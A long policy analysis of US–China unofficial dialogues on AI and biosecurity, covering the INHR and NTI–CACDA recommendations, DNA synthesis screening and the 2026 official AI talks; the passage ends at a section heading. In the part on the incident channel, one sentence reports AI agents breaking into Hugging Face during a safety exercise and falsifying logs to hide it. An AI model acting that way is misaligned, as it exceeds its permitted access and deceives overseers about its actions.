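Evaluators have trouble keeping up with either kind of model. One participant in the Washington meeting pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Laboratory skill is also hard to measure, because much of it is unwritten practical knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists therefore warns against assuming that an impressive answer gives its reader a real capability, or that today's practical obstacles will last.

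### INHR's 20 recommendations

The INHR/CNAS dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology in May 2024. The group met in Thailand, in the United States and online, and in 2025 consulted experts at the AI for Good summit and the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) covers highly capable models, both general and biological. It deals only with harms that could have a global impact, not smaller crimes such as poisonings.

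Three of the recommendations concern training, eight concern testing and industry practice, five concern national policy and four concern international cooperation. These are the most specific:

- **Evaluations before release.** Governments should involve companies in writing standards for safety tests that take place before a model goes into use. The standards should include capability thresholds, so that a developer knows in advance which abilities call for stronger safeguards. Makers of biological models could assess the risks before they even start development.
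- **Government red-teaming.** Governments should be able to search models for dangerous abilities themselves or oversee others who do, and then have "blue teams" fix the weaknesses.
- **Limits on some open models.** Governments should consider when to restrict access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The example is a model trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.
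- **Synthesis screening.** Rules should cover companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA, their customers, and manufacturers of machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.
- **Contact points.** Each government should name one agency to connect its own security, health and AI bodies, and an agency that other governments can contact.

In its advice on red-teaming, INHR tells governments not to check in a laboratory whether a model's dangerous design works, because building the design could create the very thing the test was meant to prevent. It recommends that they develop safe substitute experiments with companies where necessary. Substitutes give weaker evidence, since a model may do well on a harmless task and badly on the dangerous one, or the reverse. INHR also asks for tests of models together with the robots and software around them, much as the white paper on military AI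 asked for tests of whole systems.

Open weights are the most contentious subject in the text, so the wording is cautious. After a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. But open release also helps scientists who cannot afford to build their own models. INHR asks governments to consider "under what circumstances" restrictions "might be appropriate", wording that doesn't commit supporters to any restriction.

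The contact points would have a practical use. If a Chinese AI company noticed that an account abroad kept trying to get dangerous biological advice, it might not know today which foreign agency would take a warning seriously. With a named agency in each country, the company could tell its own government, which could pass on the warning the same day. This should be easier than using the military hotline that Tianjiao Jiang proposed in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, because the message concerns a third party and neither government has to explain its own conduct.

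### Who endorsed it

Fourteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, including INHR's Geneva branch. Four have a base in China: Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Horizon Insights Center and Concordia AI, which also works in Singapore. St Petersburg State University in Russia and the United Services Institution of India also endorsed them. The American endorsers include the Johns Hopkins University Center for Health Security, the Council on Strategic Risks and Sentinel Bio. The rest come from Britain, Poland, Switzerland and Guinea.

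CNAS co-hosted the dialogue and its experts helped write the text, but it is not on the list. Its policy is not to endorse documents as an institution, so its absence doesn't show whether its experts agreed. INHR says the recommendations do not necessarily reflect the views of all participants. The endorsements are therefore better evidence of agreement than participation in the working group, though none of the fourteen endorsers is a government.

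Some endorsers also have a stake in the outcome. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss-based organisation, supports free screening software. It would gain influence if governments required screening, though it knows better than most how screening works.

### The Tianjin guidelines

INHR cites the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists as a useful precedent for codes of conduct. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, developed the guidelines with the biosecurity centres at Tianjin and Johns Hopkins universities and published them in 2021. Their ten principles include obeying the law, managing risks during research, providing training, and taking care when publishing results. Universities and scientific societies can adapt them for their own codes.

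Chinese and American institutions wrote the biosecurity guidelines together and kept cooperating afterwards, as both centres later endorsed INHR's recommendations. A code of conduct helps honest scientists notice risks they might have overlooked and gives colleagues grounds to object. It has little effect on someone who intends harm, but screening can help in that case because a supplier can refuse an order whatever the customer intends.

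### The NTI–CACDA statement

NTI and CACDA first held a biosecurity exchange in 2024 and met again online in January 2025. According to NTI (2025), participants in the January meeting discussed oversight of dual-use research (work that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends), DNA screening, AI in the life sciences and the training of young specialists. The two sides met in Beijing in November 2025. NTI describes the participants as experts from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations, which makes this a Track 2 dialogue. But CACDA is affiliated with the Chinese foreign ministry and was a partner in the nuclear dialogue that ended in 2019, so its participants probably have better access to officials than most people in Track 2 dialogues.

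The November meeting led to NTI and CACDA's *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, signed by the dialogue's co-chairs, Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng of CACDA. They ask the international community to:

1. Treat the prevention of misuse by non-state actors as a shared priority.
2. Take part in joint assessments of new biological risks, including those from AI.
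3. Invest in safeguards, among them technical guardrails on AI for biology.
4. Pursue mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, in line with each country's laws and practices.
5. Support experts in jointly writing standards for the oversight of dual-use research.
6. Develop national and international frameworks against the risks of "mirror life", which nobody should ever create.
7. Keep training the next generation of specialists.

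Many molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so scientists fear that a mirror bacterium could spread through people, animals and plants with little resistance.

The sixth point contains the only absolute prohibition in either text. It was probably easy to accept because no government has to give up anything it already has, and a mirror organism would threaten its makers as much as others. The proposed limits on neural networks in military systems had neither advantage. Scientists can make individual mirror molecules for medical research, and a framework would have to specify how far such work may go before it counts as a step towards a living organism, which the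 statement does not do.

The experts may have made some progress on the fourth point during the talks. In January 2025 they discussed "best practices" for DNA screening, a phrase that usually refers to voluntary measures. Ten months later the two organisations asked governments to pursue compulsory ones.

### The two texts compared

| Subject | INHR | NTI and CACDA |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind it | 14 organisations from several countries | One American and one Chinese organisation |
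| AI models | Detailed advice on tests, red teams and open weights | Joint risk assessments and "technical guardrails" |
| DNA screening | Governments should establish policies, which could include legal requirements | Governments should pursue mandatory rules |
| Mirror life | Not mentioned | Nobody should ever create it |
| Dual-use research | No separate recommendation | Experts should write joint standards for oversight |
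| Contact between governments | A named agency in each country | Continued exchanges among experts |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Strengthen it, for instance with expert scientific advice | Not mentioned |

INHR's text is more useful to an official who has to write rules for AI companies. The NTI–CACDA statement is better evidence of what an American and a Chinese organisation can jointly support, because both endorsed the same seven points without a disclaimer about dissenting participants. The statement is firmer than INHR's text on screening but much vaguer on AI. NTI has separately called for "managed access" to risky biological models, where developers would let only approved users work with them, but the joint statement does not include that proposal.

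### Screening a DNA order

Scientists routinely order DNA online by submitting a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and sends it to them. Berman (2026) notes in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* that a Guardian journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA sent to a private address in 2006, and that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in 2024 how easily they could obtain fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

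*Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening* (Wang, Sun and Zhang, 2025) describes three stages of checks under American guidance. All three authors belong to the Tianjin University centre that endorsed INHR's text. For example, a university researcher might order a piece of DNA for a new diagnostic test, and the piece might resemble part of a dangerous virus.

The supplier's software first compares the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which come mainly from official lists of dangerous agents and toxins. The order matches an entry, so the supplier asks the customer what the DNA is for, where the researcher works and who is responsible for biosafety there. It may also ask for proof of internal approval or earlier publications. The researcher's documents are in order, and the supplier ships the DNA.

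If a private individual orders the same sequence, gives a home address and offers a vague explanation, the supplier goes on to the third stage, a closer follow-up. If that doesn't resolve the doubt, the supplier holds the order and reports it to the authorities. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes a division of labour in which companies detect, refuse and report suspicious orders, while governments investigate whether a criminal is behind them.

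The customer check matters so much because most flagged orders are harmless. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders, one of them malicious, and its software flags that one and 1 percent of the others. Staff must then review about 1,000 harmless orders along with the dangerous one. At half an hour each, the reviews take about 500 hours, and a competitor that skips them avoids that cost. Wang and colleagues report that false alarms are common, partly because dangerous organisms also carry ordinary genes unrelated to disease.

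Screening also protects better against an untrained person following a chatbot's advice than against a skilled scientist using a biological model. The untrained person would probably try to obtain material from a known pathogen, which the databases cover best, while the scientist might design a sequence that resembles nothing in them. Researchers at IBBIS, Microsoft and elsewhere are therefore developing tools that estimate what a sequence does, but according to Berman these methods are still unfinished. Stricter settings would catch more dangerous designs but also produce more false alarms.

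### The American rules in 2026

The US government first issued voluntary advice on screening in 2010. In 2024 it adopted a framework under which federally funded scientists were to buy only from companies that declared they screened. In May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise the framework. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), this left the path ahead uncertain.

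The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified (the 2010 advice applied only from 200)
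- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's laboratory. A machine must not run any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will test screening programs and suppliers instead of accepting their declarations. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

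In the example above, the university researcher will probably have to use a certified supplier, since many university laboratories depend on federal grants. The private individual can look for a supplier that does no screening. Certified suppliers may choose to check every customer, but NTI notes that nothing requires them to check private ones. Export controls do not cover domestic sales. The American policy is therefore strictest for people whose universities already supervise them and weakest for the non-state actors whom both texts identify as the main concern.

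Congress could extend the rules to all gene synthesis providers. A Senate bill from January 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, would have the Commerce Department require them to screen orders and customers. The House has a similar bill. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter of 3 June 2026 from scientists, security experts and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening. Major synthesis companies also support a law, because it would impose the same costs on competitors. In November NTI urged Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next session.

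American policy on dual-use research has moved away from the joint statement. In July 2026 the White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bans federal funding for work whose risks it judges too great "in any circumstance". According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves an entity such as a country of concern. The executive order behind the policy gave China as an example. American and Chinese experts can still write joint standards, as the fifth point of the statement proposes, but an American biologist who depends on federal grants now has good reason to be careful about contributing to them.

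### The Chinese rules, and whose list to use

China has no general requirement to screen either. Wang and colleagues reported in September 2025 that no country's law expressly required suppliers to check orders and customers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, also reports that China has no mandatory national system yet, though two large suppliers with roots there, BGI and GenScript, belong to an international consortium whose members promise to screen. China's Biosecurity Law does make biotechnology organisations responsible for identifying and handling risks, and Wang and colleagues argue that screening would be a good way to meet that duty.

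Their main objection is to the American design of the existing tools. The American guidance has suppliers check customers against a US government list of foreign people and organisations under trade restrictions. A Chinese supplier using software built on that guidance could end up enforcing American export policy against Chinese customers. For example, if a Chinese university on the list ordered a gene for crop research, the software might delay the order for reasons unrelated to biological danger. The software's operator could also collect information about Chinese research, which raises questions under China's data laws.

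Wang and colleagues want China to build its own database, software and rules, give priority to screening inside the country, and help write international standards. The joint statement allows for this because the rules it recommends would be "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". That phrase probably made the fourth point possible, but it also lets the two governments adopt systems that refuse different orders, so a criminal whose order fails in one country could try the other.

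*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American requirements without any diplomacy, to keep access to American buyers. Chinese suppliers have a considerable incentive to do so, because China accounted for only about an eighth of the world market for DNA synthesis in 2023, according to figures in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (Zhang 2025). Weiwen Zhang, who presented those figures, also co-wrote the Tianjin paper. But the Tianjin paper objects to American rules spreading in this way, and their spread may strengthen the case in Beijing for a separate system.

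Unofficial experts could compare the two countries' lists of dangerous sequences, which depend mostly on biology. The customer lists depend on politics and don't need to be identical. The experts could also run a joint test that sends the same set of harmless and simulated dangerous orders through both systems and counts the disagreements. NTI's president, Christine Wormuth, wants biosecurity high on the agenda of the official AI talks, and these comparisons would give officials something specific to discuss.

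### Why both texts focus on non-state actors

Article 1 of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its 188 member states to develop or keep biological weapons, and Article 4 requires them to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. INHR and NTI–CACDA deal almost entirely with the Article 4 duty. The NTI–CACDA joint statement refers to non-state actors in its introduction and first point, while INHR reaffirms the norm against biological weapons and proposes scientific advice for the Convention's members. Neither text proposes a way to check whether states themselves are complying with the Convention.

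One reason is that terrorism gives the two countries a common enemy, which they can discuss without accusing anyone in the room.

Discussions of state programmes quickly turn into accusations. At the Livermore workshop, participants drawing on public US assessments said that China almost certainly had the capability to develop biological weapons, though they could not tell whether it had stockpiles. They thought Russia and North Korea probably had stockpiles. In a 2020 defence paper, China denied any interest in offensive weapons, and Chinese and Russian officials have accused the United States of running biological warfare projects under a programme set up to reduce weapons threats. Unofficial experts cannot settle these claims because the evidence is secret and they have no right to carry out inspections.

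Verification is also harder than for missiles. A laboratory that develops vaccines uses much of the same equipment and knowledge as one that develops weapons, and a government can describe research on a dangerous agent as defensive. The Convention has no inspectors, and Buchanan and colleagues report the view that it has been unable to deal with suspicions about its most powerful members.

The narrow focus is a strength for screening, because a supplier in Shanghai that refuses a suspicious order makes Americans safer whether or not Beijing is honest about its military laboratories. Berman argues that Article 4 of the Biological Weapons Convention now obliges states to make suppliers screen, because the measures that were sufficient fifty years ago no longer are. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. If Article 4 does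 require this, the two organisations are asking governments to carry out a duty they already have.

The focus on non-state groups avoids the military danger posed by states. The Livermore participants thought that terrorist groups mostly lacked either the intent or the means, whereas states have laboratories, money and trained scientists. Biological models most help people who are already skilled, many of whom work for governments. Screening DNA orders would not stop a state that can make its own DNA. The distinction between states and non-state groups can also be unclear, since a government might help an armed group that acts on its behalf.

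A dialogue could approach the subject without asking anyone to admit wrongdoing. Members of the Convention already exchange annual declarations about matters such as biodefence research, and retired officials from both countries could discuss which details in them would reassure the other side and which would reveal secrets. Some Livermore participants similarly suggested a think tank for sustained discussion of biological weapons. They pointed to American reports on foreign chemical weapons programmes as a model for publishing useful information without exposing intelligence. INHR's proposed scientific advisory process could consider how AI changes the line between defensive and offensive research. This would not verify anything, but it would extend the discussion to governments' own laboratories, which have so far received less attention than those run by others.

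## How far the talks have moved governments

By late 2026 the American and Chinese governments had taken up several ideas that unofficial experts had also worked on, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a channel for reporting AI incidents and an exchange of methods for testing advanced models. Some participants in the dialogues claim part of the credit. Washington supported human control over nuclear weapons before the experts agreed on it, so any influence the experts had was probably on Beijing, where there is the least public evidence.

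### The official record

| Date | Place | What the governments did | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI | Statement from each government |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Officials held the first meeting | Separate accounts, no joint text |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement from each government |
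| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agreed to official talks on AI | Summit outcome |
| September 2026 | New York and Washington | Officials discussed AI during trade talks; the presidents agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | US fact sheet and a more general Chinese account |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions | Oral account by the US treasury secretary |

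The 2024 statement is the firmest item in the table because both governments put the same commitment in writing. But it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, apart from a promise by the two presidents to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner. The 2026 understanding covers far more military activity, but neither government has published its terms.

### The Geneva meeting

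Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and worked on China policy in President Obama's National Security Council, has called the official US-China meeting of May 2024 "shambolic". The American delegation, from the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted to talk about the risks of advanced AI and complained about Chinese misuse of it. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official responsible for North America, protested against American restrictions on technology. The two sides held no second meeting before Biden left office.

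Hass works for an institution that convenes unofficial talks, so he has a reason to think that officials need help. American officials had said beforehand that they expected no agreements from Geneva, so the lack of results was partly deliberate. Even so, the six months between the Woodside summit and the Geneva talks were enough time to settle an agenda and match the delegations' expertise.

If Hass is right, either the unofficial experts had not prepared enough or officials had not used their work. By the Geneva meeting, the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had met at least nine times and compared dozens of terms. But they published the American glossary only in August 2024, three months after the meeting, and their reports to officials were private. The diplomats could have brought two lists of definitions and a few accident scenarios to compare, but no such material appears in the public accounts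 of the meeting.

The presidents agreed on the one-sentence human-control statement six months later, at their own meeting in Lima. The official talks in Geneva were disorganised, though they may have helped the two governments learn each other's positions. The governments were still able to agree on the statement when both leaders wanted it.

### The agreements of September 2026

Before Xi's visit to Washington, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The Americans proposed a dialogue through which each government could notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to War on the Rocks. At a briefing, China's commerce ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and He led the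 talks, according to CCTV News's report on the briefing (2026).

Diplomats and security officials had handled the Geneva meeting. Moving the subject to the trade consultations gave it powerful sponsors, since Bessent and He report directly to their presidents. The move may also have made work harder for the convenors of military dialogues, who had spent years getting to know people in defence and foreign ministries. They still have some contact with the new officials. In November, Bessent gave his main speech on the dialogue to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs its own unofficial talks on the digital economy.

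The two governments described the summit differently. According to the White House, the presidents agreed to create the Super Intelligence Dialogue, hold its next exchange by November and set up a channel for "SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese account kept the word AI. According to that account, the two countries "can continue their dialogue", exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse, and AI must stay under human control. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

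Neither side had defined an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger could be an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. In one recent case, Reuters reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

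Triolo thinks each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Without that rule, a Chinese official could honestly report that nothing had happened, because no company had told him otherwise. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and technical staff would have to run the system. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

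Melanie Sisson, the Brookings scholar who wrote the dialogue's essay on AI crises, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If either affected nuclear command, she says, both leaders should hear about it quickly. An AI company's report of an escaped agent could go through technical staff, but a fault in a warning network might leave only minutes to respond, so the two governments may need separate channels for the two kinds of incident.

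Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks these limited results may be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allow. He notes that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. But he sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

### The exchange due by November

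On 10 November Bessent said preparations had begun. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reported later that month that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date and their teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. That is more preparation than Hass saw in the Geneva meeting.

It is unclear whether the exchange took place. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December. The Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November was probably not the exchange, because five days later Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for November in an opinion piece for the Chinese magazine Caixin. A short delay would matter little, but a long one would leave the incident channel without agreed rules, because officials were expected to start writing them at this meeting.

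*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October article from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to Chinese state television, lists three likely subjects for the November dialogue on AI between China and the United States. The two governments could agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information, as well as what happens if one side fails to report. They could also bring AI into wider exchanges that give other countries more of a voice.

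The author had spoken with leading participants in the US–China Track 2 talks and with people close to the Chinese negotiators, so the article is some evidence that unofficial experts and officials were thinking about the same problems that autumn. It does not show which group had the ideas first. The author may also have combined the experts' hopes and the negotiators' plans in one list, so the agenda could be less settled than it looks.

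The demand for consequences when a government fails to report goes further than anything in the American account of the channel. It would also be difficult to apply, because one government would have to know about an incident that the other had hidden, and showing how it knew might expose its spies.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on the role of humans in military decisions. The agreement does not appear in any of the written statements released after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

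Bessent described the agreement between Trump and Xi in ways that do not mean the same thing. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said in one interview that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

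Suppose an admiral orders 200 armed drones to clear a stretch of sea, and the drones then choose their own targets. The operation complies with the second version because a human launched it, but it violates the first because no human is involved in choosing the targets.

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the same question of whether a commander has to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. The Pentagon could accept a rule requiring approval of the operation without changing any of its current programmes, while a rule requiring approval of every strike would seriously restrict autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

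Chinese officials have not contradicted Bessent, but they have confirmed much less. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The foreign ministry's account did not mention limits on military systems. Xi may have made a general remark about human control that Bessent heard as a military commitment, or he may have agreed to more than his officials wanted to publish.

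Trump and Xi had an obvious chance to put a commitment on human control in writing the same day in Shenzhen, when they issued a joint declaration with President Putin. It reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) does not mention AI. Russia has never joined the Biden–Xi statement, and a clause on human control might have needed long negotiation. Still, the three countries are among the five whose experts had recommended a joint declaration on human control.

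Trump and Xi may have another opportunity in December, when a fourth summit is expected at the G20 meeting in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Did the dialogues bring about the 2023 agreement?

As with Pugwash, the talks' influence depends on whether participants reached people with power and whether those people would have acted differently without the talks. The evidence of influence is stronger if the idea appeared in the talks first and officials confirm that the talks mattered.

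An anonymous participant has claimed that unofficial talks helped produce the agreement on AI at the 2023 summit. The timing fits, since the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was already four years old, and the dialogue also sent reports to government departments.

However, the idea that Washington and Beijing should talk about AI was by then too common to have a single source. Henry Kissinger met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, and that October he and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison publicly urged Biden and Xi to take up AI at their summit. Two weeks before the summit, both governments signed the declaration on AI risks at Britain's Bletchley Park conference. ChatGPT had been public for a year, and many leaders were asking their staff what to do about AI.

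The claim is hard to test because the participant is anonymous. A former official with good contacts might know that a particular memo reached the White House, but readers cannot ask which one. Neither government mentioned unofficial talks when it announced the agreement. The talks could plausibly have contributed, perhaps by convincing officials that Chinese experts would discuss the subject seriously, but there is little reason to think that the agreement depended on them. Some of the competing influences, such as Kissinger's visit, were also unofficial diplomacy.

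### Did they bring about the 2024 nuclear statement?

The match is much closer here, because the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had reported agreement on the same principle by the spring of 2024, months before the presidents endorsed it. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, has linked the dialogue to the official statement. As a former Pentagon official, he knows how such ideas move through a government, but he also has an interest in the dialogue being seen as influential.

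The US government did not need the dialogue to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. In its October 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decision, and Britain, France and the United States had made a similar joint promise that summer. The first version of the US-led declaration on military AI, in February 2023, included human control of nuclear weapons. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, proposed in a speech to the Arms Control Association that all five permanent members of the Security Council make the commitment. The South China Morning Post reported just before the Woodside summit that Biden and Xi would make a pledge covering AI in nuclear command, but they did not. American officials were therefore publicly asking for the pledge at least nine months before the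 teams reported their understanding.

Beijing was reportedly still resisting American proposals in June 2024 but had agreed by November, so something changed its position in those five months.

Beijing's resistance strengthens the case that the dialogue influenced it in one way and weakens it in another. Evidence that Beijing was reluctant lowers the chance that it would have agreed anyway, so whatever persuaded it deserves more credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing had a 60 percent chance of accepting the statement without a dialogue and an 80 percent chance with one. If it accepted after a dialogue, the chance that the dialogue made the difference is (80 − 60)/80, or 25 percent. If its chance without a dialogue had been only 20 percent, the figure would be 75 percent. This calculation assumes that a dialogue never makes agreement less likely.

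But Beijing was resisting after the Chinese experts had accepted the principle, so their acceptance was not enough by itself, at least not at once. The earlier nuclear dialogue is a reason for caution, because Chinese experts favoured official talks for years while their leaders refused.

The wording of the Lima statement is weak evidence that the dialogue influenced it. Like the experts' shared understanding, the statement covers only the nuclear decision itself, whereas the joint promise of 2022 also covered the steps that inform that decision. A Chinese official looking for acceptable language could have found it in a report from Tsinghua. But negotiators often narrow a sentence by deleting the parts one side dislikes, so they could have arrived at this wording without drawing on the experts' work.

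Beijing also had ordinary reasons to agree. The statement required China to give up little, since no public evidence suggests that it planned to let software launch its missiles. Agreeing also gave Xi a friendly result from his last meeting with Biden. American officials had been pressing for the statement for more than a year.

The dialogue may have helped persuade Beijing to agree to the Lima statement, but it is unlikely to be why Washington agreed. Better evidence would have to come from Chinese records. Historians of Pugwash have a draft report from a Soviet scientist's papers that connects the meetings with treaties. A dated Tsinghua report to the foreign ministry with an official's comments on it would similarly connect the dialogue with the Lima statement, but nobody outside the Chinese government is likely to see one soon.

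### How nuclear states voted at the United Nations

A General Assembly resolution in late 2025 on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications tested the nuclear powers' commitment. More than 110 states supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China abstained.

Three of the four governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and these votes do not mean that the four want machines to decide on nuclear war. The resolution covered the whole command system, which is much broader than the final decision. It also came from states without nuclear weapons, whose advice on nuclear forces the nuclear powers usually reject. China's abstention fits its habit of supporting restraint in general terms while avoiding commitments about its own forces.

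The result is still discouraging for the experts from the five countries who recommended safeguards for AI in nuclear command in December 2024. A year later, none of their governments voted for a non-binding General Assembly text on the same subject. However, the experts had mostly wanted the five governments to act together, and a government might support that while opposing action through the General Assembly. The Shenzhen declaration was a chance for three of the five to act together.

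### The incident channel

At first, the talks seem more likely to have influenced the incident channel, because Kahl had proposed procedures for this kind of communication and Tianjiao Jiang had proposed a military hotline.

The timing does not support Jiang's claim. Brookings published his proposal shortly before the September summit, and Bessent was already presenting the American plan the weekend before the summit. An official might have seen a draft, but governments rarely design a proposal in days. Hotlines are also among the most familiar ideas in diplomacy, and the break-in at Hugging Face gave American officials their own reason to want one for AI.

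The channel the governments announced also differs from the one the military experts wanted. Jiang's hotline would connect armed forces during a crisis. Most of the incidents that Triolo and Chan expect the announced channel to cover would start at an AI company or on a civilian network. Unless the governments define incidents broadly, the channel may not cover a drone that fires on a patrol boat.

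Little of the dialogues' work circulates outside them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, who was not involved in the dialogues, complained to VOA that there were too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have been playing such scenarios for years, but most of the results are private. Officials may have received them in briefings, but most of the specialists who could have tested them and pressed governments to use them have not.

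### Testing and biological risks

Bessent brought testing into the official talks in his speech of 10 November, when he said he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The wording resembles that of the INHR/CNAS white paper on military AI, which recommended sharing test practices two years earlier.

The white paper, though, deals with weapons and military decision-support systems, while Bessent was speaking about advanced models that companies release to the public. INHR's December 2025 recommendations on biological risks are a closer match to his remarks because they include safety tests before release.

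Officials also had other sources for this idea. American and British government institutes were already testing some companies' models before release in 2024. INHR's consultations in Shanghai may have helped make the subject familiar to Chinese officials, but neither government has publicly confirmed this. American policy on military testing moved away from the experts' recommendations while they were promoting them, with the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office.

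In his article, Abiri argues that the two governments should go beyond exchanging practices in their official talks and compare what developers must do before they release a system. This would be politically difficult in Washington, since Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Official statements on AI began to cover biological risks in 2026 too, but less precisely. The Chinese account of the September summit refers to jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse of AI", which would cover a terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen, but it doesn't mention biological risks explicitly. The reports of Bessent's November speech mention testing and human judgment but not biology. No published outcome of the official talks includes the experts' most specific request, that both countries screen orders of synthetic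 DNA.

The concern is older than INHR's recommendations of December 2025 and the joint statement from NTI and its Chinese partner, CACDA. China warned in its official framework for AI safety in September 2024 that AI could make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of an AI verification system.

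The experts have a better claim to have influenced what governments might do about the concern. Officials in both capitals had named the danger separately, and NTI, an American organisation, and CACDA, a Chinese one, then wrote a measure they could both support. Chinese diplomats probably at least know the text, because CACDA has ties to the foreign ministry. The American screening rules of November 2026 cannot be credited to the statement, because they carry out an executive order that Trump signed six months before it, in May 2025.

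## Objections to the talks and how convenors answer them

Some critics object to the dialogues regardless of their effect on policy. They argue that Chinese participants answer to their state, that spies may attend, and that discussing safety can reveal secrets. Critics can also ask who chose the topics and who was not invited. Most published criticism concerns US–China talks in general, so it applies only partly to the military AI dialogues.

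### Chinese participants and the state

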